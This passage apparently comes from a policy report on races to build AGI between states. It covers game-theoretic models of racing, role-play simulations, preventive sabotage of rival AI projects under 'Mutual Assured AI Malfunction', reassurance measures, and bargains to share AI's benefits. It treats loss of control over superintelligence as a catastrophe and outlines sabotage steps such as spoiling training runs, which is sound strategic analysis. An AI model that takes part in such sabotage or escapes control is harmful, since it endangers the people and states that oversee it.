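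### When does danger restrain a race?

Three models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop states from racing. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculate which of two games a pair of countries is playing. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either one accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

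Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is worth more than the danger:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the cost c is larger than the gain from accelerating, the countries are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is 10 and a trust dilemma if it is 40. If the country that comes second could count on 80 instead of 20, the gain would fall to 6, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make joint restraint stable even if the danger stayed the same.

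In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose c is 10, so the temptation to accelerate exceeds the danger by 14, and each country commits to one pace for the whole race. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 percent per round, joint restraint holds as long as careful development earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development has to earn at least 14 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may already be hard, since faster developers probably also earn more from ordinary AI. The threat of permanent retaliation can help when AGI is still far off, but only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

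If the rival is already accelerating, a country in this model bears the cost c whatever it does, and holding back only lowers its chance of winning. It therefore accelerates too, however large c is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its model on the assumption that the winner takes all. Suppose that deploying AGI requires an investment of 1 and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, in which each side loses 20. If there is no disaster, the state that deploys gets the prize and the other gets nothing. Both face the same expected loss of 4 from a disaster, so this loss cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if 0.8 × the prize is more than 1, so any prize above 1.25 is enough.

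Deploying is better for a state than nobody deploying only if 0.8 × the prize is more than 5, so the prize must be above 6.25. For any prize between 1.25 and 6.25, a state would deploy even though it expects a loss. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 20, the range would extend up to 26.25, but its lower end would stay at 1.25, so the worse disaster would not deter any state from deploying.

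This result depends on the assumption that if a state waits, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. In the model, time spent on safety research makes AGI safer, but waiting doesn't reduce the danger because the rival deploys anyway. If one state's pause led the other to pause or test for longer, the danger would no longer be the same whether the state raced or waited. The model therefore describes the last weeks of a race better than the years before, when governments can still influence one another.

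In the same model, a state that considers itself more careful than its rival may race even for a worthless prize. Suppose it believes that its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 percent. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 5 percent of 20, or 1, which is enough to cover the whole investment. The more the state fears disaster, the more eager it is to race. This may be the best argument for racing, since a careful winner would be safer than a careless one, but both states can believe they are the more careful one, and at most one of them can be right.

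### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting one state's caution reduce the danger even when its rival races. Each of two states chooses to pause, which is perfectly safe, or to race, which causes a disaster 15 percent of the time if that state wins. Four variables determine what they do:

- the capability gap between leader and follower
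- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which works like the luck that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added to the race

If victory is worth 1 (W = 1), a safe defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C. A government that considers subjugation as bad as extinction therefore has a C of 0. If C is 5, the gap between defeat and disaster is five times the gap between victory and defeat.

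When two rivals are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better if C is above about 1.6. If the rival races instead, pausing cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 percent but reduces the chance of disaster only from 15 to 12 percent, so pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

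The formulas in the paper give these ranges of C for other situations:

| Situation | Both race | Only the follower races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7 | below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Level rivals, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

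Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes, in column order, Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or luck plays a larger role. A gap between leader and follower lets the leader pause, but over a range of costs the follower takes advantage of the pause and races.

Those three percentage points explain why this model's conclusion differs from that of the other two. In the RAND and suicide-region models, pausing alone does not reduce the danger from a racing rival, so no disaster is terrible enough to justify it. In this model, pausing alone reduces the danger slightly because the careful state might still win, and a sufficiently terrible disaster makes even a slight reduction worthwhile. But since a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence first, the model fits slow, careful development better than the moratorium it is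 meant to support.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would raise their estimate of C. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows concern, but not that governments think a disaster would be several times worse than losing to a rival. Opinion in Washington is divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", VOA reports, while the president opposes anything that would stifle the technology. The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

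### What players did in simulated races

No state has yet had to decide whether to deploy superintelligence, so the closest evidence about behaviour comes from games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. They negotiate, invest in research and take secret actions, and a dice roll partly determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

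No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in private. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement.

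Results were often good, however, when states coordinated early or when players paused to check safety before reaching the most advanced AI. Pausing seems to have been easier at that stage than on the last turn, when victory was within reach. This fits the RAND model, in which restraint gets harder as AGI approaches. After years of running the games, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They considered this far better than a global catastrophe, so their C, in Roussel and colleagues' terms, had risen.

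The games are weak evidence of what governments would do. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the results of the players' actions and wrote up the lessons, partly from memory, since they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, so few had any experience of how Chinese leaders think. They also knew the session would soon end, which may have made them more reckless than officials who have to live with the consequences. On the other hand, many worked on AI or were training to do so, and even these players did not stop racing.

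### Which beliefs make racing rational?

A state that expects its rival to race regardless has a strong reason to race too, unless it considers disaster far worse than defeat and thinks its own caution would make disaster less likely. If the rival might hold back, racing makes sense if winning brings much more than coming second, haste greatly improves the odds of winning, and haste adds little danger. A government that considers defeat almost as bad as extinction will accept much more danger than one that expects to survive defeat with its independence and a share of the gains.

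A country that is comfortably ahead has the least to gain from cutting corners on safety, because it would probably win anyway. This weakens the argument, made by some American politicians, that the United States must reject restraints because it leads the world. The argument is stronger if the lead is fragile, as an average lead over China of seven months may be, but a fragile lead also leaves little time for safety work.

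The case for racing depends most on the belief that the rival will race regardless, and a government can make that belief come true by acting on it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could persuade China to start one of its own.

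## Would rivals attack a likely winner before it wins?

A state that expects to lose the race could try to stop the leader with a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two such plans that nobody carried out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

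The threatened state compares the value of fighting now with the value of accepting the shift in power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, do this in a small model where continued peace is worth 0. A war costs the threatened state c, and domination by its rival would cost it V, which is more than c. If p is the chance that the rival will dominate it, fighting is worth −c and waiting is worth −p × V. The state therefore attacks if

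p × V > c

If domination costs 100 and war costs 30, an attack pays once p is above 30 percent. This assumes that the attack always works. If it prevents domination only with probability s, the condition becomes

s × p × V > c

Suppose p is 20 percent. A covert cyberattack with a downside of 2 and a 20 percent chance of stopping the leader is worthwhile, since its expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. A missile strike with a downside of 60, because it might start a nuclear war, is not worthwhile even if it is certain to work, since its expected benefit is only 0.2 × 100 = 20. So a government might sabotage a rival's AI project even if it would not bomb it.

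The state leading the race to transformative AI would have little reason to keep its promises to a rival after winning. A war can therefore start even if both states prefer a deal to a fight and each knows exactly what the other wants and can do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to build superintelligence alone, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has no reason to start. In their view, the United States and China are already in this situation.

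Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI

A leader would struggle to protect itself. Missiles can destroy data centres above ground. Building them underground takes three to five times as long and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage an underground project, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

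Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, ensuring both sides understand the escalation ladder, and keeping AI chips away from extremist groups. Inspections would help a rival distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a project complies, without revealing its secrets. They intend the standoff to be temporary, since states that want the benefits of better AI could accept verification in return for safety from sabotage.

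The proposal applies to whoever is behind. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, asks readers to imagine that Beijing has overtaken the American laboratories and to consider how the United States might respond.

### Could a rival see the bid and stop it?

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. They think one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. But a spy who reads every message may learn only that the researchers are themselves unsure about their progress. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could only give a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up.

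It is also unclear what spies should look for. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that no obvious threshold separates acceptable progress from progress that justifies an attack. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or act too late against a dangerous one.

He also doubts that an attack would work, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a hacker can ruin one without leaving obvious signs. Such sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence, because a leader that blames the failure on bad luck has no reason to give up.

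In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence, because it slows both sides while a race speeds them up. But they expect deterrence only to delay AI progress. They also warn that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies could therefore make war more likely, even though companies need it to keep their models away from terrorists.

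### How likely is an open attack?

Mazarr argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Each superpower could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence. In the earlier RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat of attack might even encourage a state to sprint, because if it completed superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it could then stop them from attacking.

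Mazarr doubts there will be a single moment worth fighting over. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much later than others. A state that can wait another year and still act has less reason to attack now. But if it keeps waiting, it may be too weak to act by the time it is sure of the danger.

Other researchers share his doubts. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict and Burdette at the low end. Burdette also co-wrote *Six ways AI could cause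 the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025) with three others.

Much of this disagreement concerns c and s in the inequality. War between nuclear powers could be almost as bad as domination, so even a very frightened state would need to be confident that its attack would work. Past attacks offer limited guidance. The Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

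The critics at RAND would make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while dispersing, concealing and defending their own AI systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Both proposals are nearly the opposite of leaving data centres exposed. Stronger defences remove a rival's temptation to attack if it does not expect to be dominated. But a rival that does expect this may see the defences as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before they are ready.

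### Nuclear stability and Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence, the United States risks losing to a rival, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. They think such a war is less likely as long as policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a government that could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

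A race could also cause a war without anyone planning a preventive attack. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of missiles, so both sides might think they would win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons. Faster warfare would leave less time for decisions and might tempt governments to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch decision. Several countries have given assurances that they won't let AI make that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refuse.

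In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, because countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a disarming strike is enough to make a state quicker to fire in a crisis.

Taiwan, whose political status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. China might also use Taiwan to slow an American project without bombing data centres in the United States, which would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A blockade of the island would cut off its chip exports and leave the US government to decide whether to fight. The blockade would work slowly because existing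 data centres would keep running.

To reduce the third risk, Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share any methods they find for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods could also signal that a state doesn't want a race.

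### How could a leader reassure its rivals?

A likely winner can make an attack less attractive by reducing p, its rivals' estimate of the chance that it will dominate them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja rule this out in *AI deterrence is our best option*, a 2025 reply to critics of MAIM, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately. They examine a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would show that it won't threaten other countries' survival even if AI makes this easy.

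A promise of restraint by the United States is hard to believe for two reasons. Incentives that matter to it today might not matter once it dominated everyone else. Its leaders could also change, or become more aggressive as domination came within reach.

A leader can't show that it is peaceful by making a large payment in advance. Suppose the leader would lose 30 in a war, and domination would be worth 50 to a hostile leader and nothing to a peaceful one. A peaceful leader would pay up to 30 to avoid war. A hostile leader would pay up to 80, because avoiding war would also let it gain from domination. It can therefore match any payment a peaceful leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Spreading the payments over future years has the same weakness.

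A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 50 here. Damage to the country's reputation is probably too small a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, and a dominant state may care little about what other governments think. Patell and Guest therefore look for stronger measures, some of which would make domination physically difficult.

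| Measure | Cost to the leader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Reputation, if it breaks them | Talk is cheap, and intentions can change |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules AI models follow | Research time and some military uses | Models do not follow rules reliably, and developers can change the rules |
| Chips that prevent dangerous AI capabilities | Years of development and some useful research | Ordinary research can still lead to new weapons |
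| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of officials | Rivals may not notice, and officials can change |
| Strict rules for government use of AI and more oversight of secret weapons | Less speed and secrecy | New rules may suggest that new weapons are coming |
| More power for Congress over first strikes | Less freedom for the president | Legal definitions may miss AI weapons or covert action |
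| Valuable assets held by a third party | Loss of the assets if it breaks its promise | The leader may outgrow their value or retake them |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Less ability to attack | Rivals must verify them and trust that nobody can trick them |
| Automatic shutdown of key systems after a first strike | Loss of those systems, perhaps after a false alarm | The leader could build replacements without the mechanism |

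The measure on Congress would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might not meet that definition, because it could be over in hours and involve no soldiers.

For the deposit, Patell and Guest suggest placing many of the leader's AI chips in a country it does not control. The leader could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked a rival. A hostile leader would then have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time.

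A limit on where a weapon works may be easier to trust than a general ban on first strikes. To enforce the ban, a weapon's computer has to determine who attacked whom, and either side might try to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace only has to detect its own location. Rivals would still have to check that the leader was not building other missiles without the limit.

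The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. United Nations sanctions would return after a reported serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept their more speculative measures today: the deposit, the defensive weapons and the automatic shutdown. They think the other measures are too weak on their own but might reassure a rival if combined.

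Most of the measures bind the American government, although companies are developing the AI. Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A company that is far ahead could therefore provoke an attack even if its government has no plans to use its technology.

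A rival doesn't have to be fully reassured to hold back. If it counts domination as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 30, it holds back as long as it thinks the chance of being dominated is no more than 30 percent. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get it. The rival has reason to attack only if it also thinks the United States is more than 71 percent likely to use that advantage against it. Patell and Guest doubt that their measures could fully reassure a rival that is certain on all three points.

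Temporary assurance may also be enough if the rival expects to catch up or find another source of strength. Suppose a peaceful American leadership has a 10 percent chance each year of turning hostile and using its advantage. The risk is 27 percent over three years, so a rival that expects to catch up by then can wait. If catching up would take ten years, the risk rises to 65 percent, and the rival would rather fight now. A deposit that the leader could recover only several years after reaching a certain level of AI would cover the shorter period. During that time, the two sides could negotiate and the rival could develop its own AI.

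## Why agree on rules before the winner is known?

Once a government has won the race to develop transformative AI, it has little reason to limit its own power. Before anyone has won, every government can imagine losing, so it might accept limits on the winner in return for protection if it loses. Philosophers and economists developed this idea for constitutions and social justice long before anyone applied it to AI, but they disagreed about how much people should know when they choose the rules.

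### Choosing rules without knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in 1971 by asking which basic principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, race, sex, talents or religion. They would know general facts about economics and psychology, but nothing particular about themselves or their society. Anyone who wrote a rule to favour the rich would risk turning out to be poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls argued that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and an economy in which any inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

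The economist John Harsanyi imagined a thinner veil of ignorance. His chooser knows everybody's circumstances and desires, but doesn't know which of them he is. He therefore picks the rule that gives the highest average welfare.

A veil of ignorance prevents favouritism, but it doesn't settle how much the winner of an AI race should keep, because Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches can recommend different rules. Suppose one rule gives the winner a welfare of 90 and the loser 10, while another gives them 60 and 30. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first rule because its average is 50 instead of 45. Rawls's principle about inequality, which he meant for a single society, would favour the second if it applied here, because the loser does better.

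Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies Rawls's veil of ignorance to AI. He thinks people behind it would probably insist that AI be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

Rawls used an imagined agreement to work out what people's own convictions about justice commit them to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He did not mean it to bind anyone, which answers the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that an agreement nobody has made cannot do so. That is a good answer for a citizen who wants to be fair, but it gives a government that wants to develop transformative AI first no reason to sign an agreement.

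*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) explains why people would agree on rules without an imaginary veil of ignorance. They know who they are and what they want, but a constitution will govern a long series of decisions, and they can't predict whether they will be on the winning side of each one. Self-interest therefore leads them to choose rules that work well for an average member of the group, much as players might agree on the rules of a game before it starts.

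Each person in this theory weighs the harm that other people's decisions may do to him against the time and effort of reaching agreement. Requiring more people to consent to a decision reduces the harm but takes more time and effort, which rise steeply near unanimity because each person can hold out for better terms. Where a decision could take away his property or basic rights, he will want something close to a veto. By the same reasoning, a state should want something close to a veto over any decision that could end its independence.

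The AI race differs from this constitutional setting in two ways. Buchanan and Tullock assume many decisions, so people can make up losses on one with gains on another. The rivalry between AI companies looks like this today, since a company that leads now may be behind in two months. But if the first developer gained a decisive strategic advantage, only one decision would matter. Their theory also requires everyone to consent to the constitution, so nobody can impose a rule that favours himself. In an AI race, having no rule already favours the winner, and a leader who expects to win can block any rule by refusing to sign.

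### Sharing as insurance

Bostrom and colleagues treat uncertainty about who will be the first developer as a real-world, partial veil of ignorance. They add that most actors value each further unit of wealth less than the one before. An extra $10,000 a year could transform a poor family's life, but a billionaire would hardly notice it. Such actors prefer a secure share to a gamble with the same average result, so they would gain from a scheme that works like insurance, in which the winner shares some of the gains with the losers.

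Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none, even though the average is one life in both cases. States may differ from individuals here, but many governments would probably also prefer guaranteed independence to a small chance of ruling the world.

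*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the argument to the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both could accept such a deal because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. They argue that the stronger side also gains, because a sure 80 percent of a very large total is better than an 80 percent chance of all of it and a 20 percent chance of nothing.

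An investor who worries about backing the wrong company can buy shares in several. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this protection is limited, because some companies and some parts of national economies are not for sale, and values may change faster than investors can react. A state cannot buy a share of its rival's military power, so it needs an agreement instead.

Today's powers arguably have the most to insure. If AI redistributed wealth at random, on average people who are now poor would gain and existing elites would lose. The United States and China could each lose far more than a country that has little influence now.

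### How much would each side accept?

A simple calculation shows which deals both sides would prefer to a race. Suppose two states compete for all the benefits of transformative AI, and the loser gets nothing. The leader wins with probability p. Each state values a share x of the benefits at √x, so a quarter of the total is worth half as much to it as the whole.

For the leader, the race is worth

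p × √1 + (1 − p) × √0 = p

A guaranteed share x is at least as good if √x ≥ p, so the leader accepts any share of at least p². This is its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed share that it values as much as the gamble. The follower wins with probability 1 − p, so it accepts any share of at least (1 − p)². After both have received their minimum, the part left to bargain over is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

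If p is 0.8, the leader wants at least 64 percent and the follower at least 4 percent. The remaining 32 percent could go to either, so the follower can end up with anything from 4 to 36 percent.

If the race also has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster worth zero to both, and a deal would avoid it, then the race is worth only 0.8p to the leader and 0.8(1 − p) to the follower. Both would therefore accept smaller shares, and at p = 0.8 the range of possible deals widens from 0.32 to 0.56 of the total.

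| Leader's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Follower's possible share, no risk of disaster | Follower's possible share, 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 16% to 84% |
| 80% | 4% to 36% | 2.6% to 59% |
| 95% | 0.25% to 9.75% | 0.16% to 42% |
| 99% | 0.01% to 2% | 0.006% to 37% |

If the two states don't mind gambling, the value of a share is its size. Without a risk of disaster, the leader demands p and the follower demands 1 − p, which together use up the total and leave nothing to bargain over. With the 20 percent risk, their demands add up to 0.8, leaving 0.2. So the risk of disaster alone can give both sides a reason to deal, even if neither wants insurance.

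The danger adds less to the range if a deal removes only part of it. If a deal halved the risk to 10 percent, the range at p = 0.8 would be 0.46 instead of 0.56. The figures in the right-hand column also depend on the leader needing the follower's help to avoid disaster. A leader that is 99 percent sure of winning might be able to slow down alone, and would then have no need to make concessions for a deal.

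The square root is only one way to describe an actor's dislike of gambling. Economists measure this dislike with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people's index is usually above 1, and that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. An actor with an index of 1.4 would accept any guaranteed share, however tiny, rather than a gamble with even a 1 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. A superpower probably wouldn't bargain this way, so a figure meant for household incomes is probably a poor guide to how states would behave.

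Companies may have even more to gain from a deal than governments do. Suppose, as before, that four American companies each have about a 19 percent chance of being first. By the square-root rule, each would accept a guaranteed 3.5 percent of the total. Their minimums add up to 14 percent, whereas a government with their combined 75 percent chance of winning would insist on 56 percent. But a deal among companies needs more parties to sign, and each can hold out for a larger share, which is the bargaining cost that Buchanan and Tullock describe. Competition law could also be an obstacle.

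### Who would refuse?

A leader who feels sure of winning sees little reason to insure against losing. Whether a deal is possible depends on how each side rates its chances, and both can be too optimistic. Without a risk of disaster, a deal is possible only if the squares of their estimated chances add up to no more than 1. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance, the sum is 0.98 and a deal is barely possible. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance, the sum is 1.125 and no deal is acceptable to both. If both also recognise a 20 percent risk of disaster, that sum falls to 0.72 and a deal becomes possible again.

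Confidence about who will win is easier to defend for countries than for companies, since companies have so often overtaken one another in building the best AI model. Even an official who is certain that the United States will win has reason to want some rules, because he doesn't know whether his party will be in office then or whether the government will control the technology.

Some actors would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a moderate share. Suppose two states each value a share x at x², so that half the total is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it demands at least 89 percent and the follower demands at least 45 percent. No deal can satisfy both, because their demands add up to more than 100 percent. A 20 percent risk of disaster lowers the demands only to 80 and 40 percent, which still total more than 100.

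A ruler might want all or nothing because he values supremacy for its own sake or wants to impose one ideology on the world. In principle, two such rulers should still prefer drawing lots at the same odds as in the race, since this avoids the risk of disaster. But the loser seems unlikely to accept the result. A deal is more realistic if only the follower wants all or nothing. Given the risk of disaster, a leader who dislikes gambling needs 41 percent and the follower needs 40, which leaves 19 percent.

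A state might also seem to want everything because it fears that a rival with 80 percent of the world's power could easily seize the other 20. Such a state may not want to dominate anyone, and it would accept a smaller share if it believed that share was safe. The share's safety depends on whether anyone can hold the winner to its promises.

Most of the world has no realistic chance of winning, which is a harder problem for the insurance argument. About four in five people live outside the United States and China. In the calculation, a party with no chance of winning has a minimum share of zero, and the others gain nothing by insuring it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk if someone built superintelligence. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well.

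People like her have had little say so far. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which companies had produced the largest share, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Including every country in the first agreement would make it fairer but slower, because each could hold out for better terms. Two leading states might reach a deal sooner on their own, but they would have little reason to protect anyone else.

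A country that makes chips or chipmaking machines can bargain over access to them, even if it has no chance of building transformative AI itself. For other outsiders, the best hope may be that helping them would cost very little. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Such a state would need only a little generosity to help, but the insurance argument gives it no reason to be generous.

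### A fair rule or a bargain between unequal powers?

Rawls wanted to stop powerful people from using their "threat advantage" to get better terms, but real negotiators know their strengths and use them. In the example with p = 0.8 and no risk of disaster, splitting the disputed part evenly gives the leader 80 percent and the follower 20 percent. For any p, the even split gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, so it reflects who is ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this division in their examples.

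If neither state knew which was ahead, both would choose equal shares, because each would be as likely to be the follower as the leader. A leader that knows it has an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, since it wants at least 64 percent. With a 20 percent risk of disaster, however, its minimum falls to 41 percent, so it would accept an equal split. A shared danger can make a fair rule acceptable to a leader that would otherwise reject it. At that level of risk, the leader accepts equal shares until its chance of winning exceeds about 88 percent.

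Equal shares for two states would still be unfair to everyone else. The leading state might also reject equal shares and use its stronger position to demand more. Real uncertainty about who will win gives governments a reason to sign an actual agreement, which Rawls's thought experiment cannot do. But the agreement will be less fair than the one Rawls had in mind, because the parties know too much about their own positions.

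Buchanan and Tullock recognised this limit, writing that a dominant group sure of its position would never adopt equal rules for purely economic reasons. Their theory works only if no group expects to stay dominant. They added that a dominant group might offer equality for other reasons, but that weaker groups rarely believe such an offer is meant to help them. Chinese leaders could be just as suspicious of an American offer to share power.

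An unequal bargain can still benefit the weaker side. A follower with a 20 percent chance of winning is better off with a guaranteed 20 percent share than with the race, even if a fair rule would have given it half. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, the guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much to the follower as the gamble.

The two sides might also want a deal and fail to reach one. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that coordination on AI is structurally harder than nuclear arms control was, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that each actor gains from racing whatever its rivals do. That assumption is false if superintelligence is dangerous enough to turn the race into a trust dilemma, but even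 then it would be hard to separate uses and verify compliance.

### Why the chance may expire

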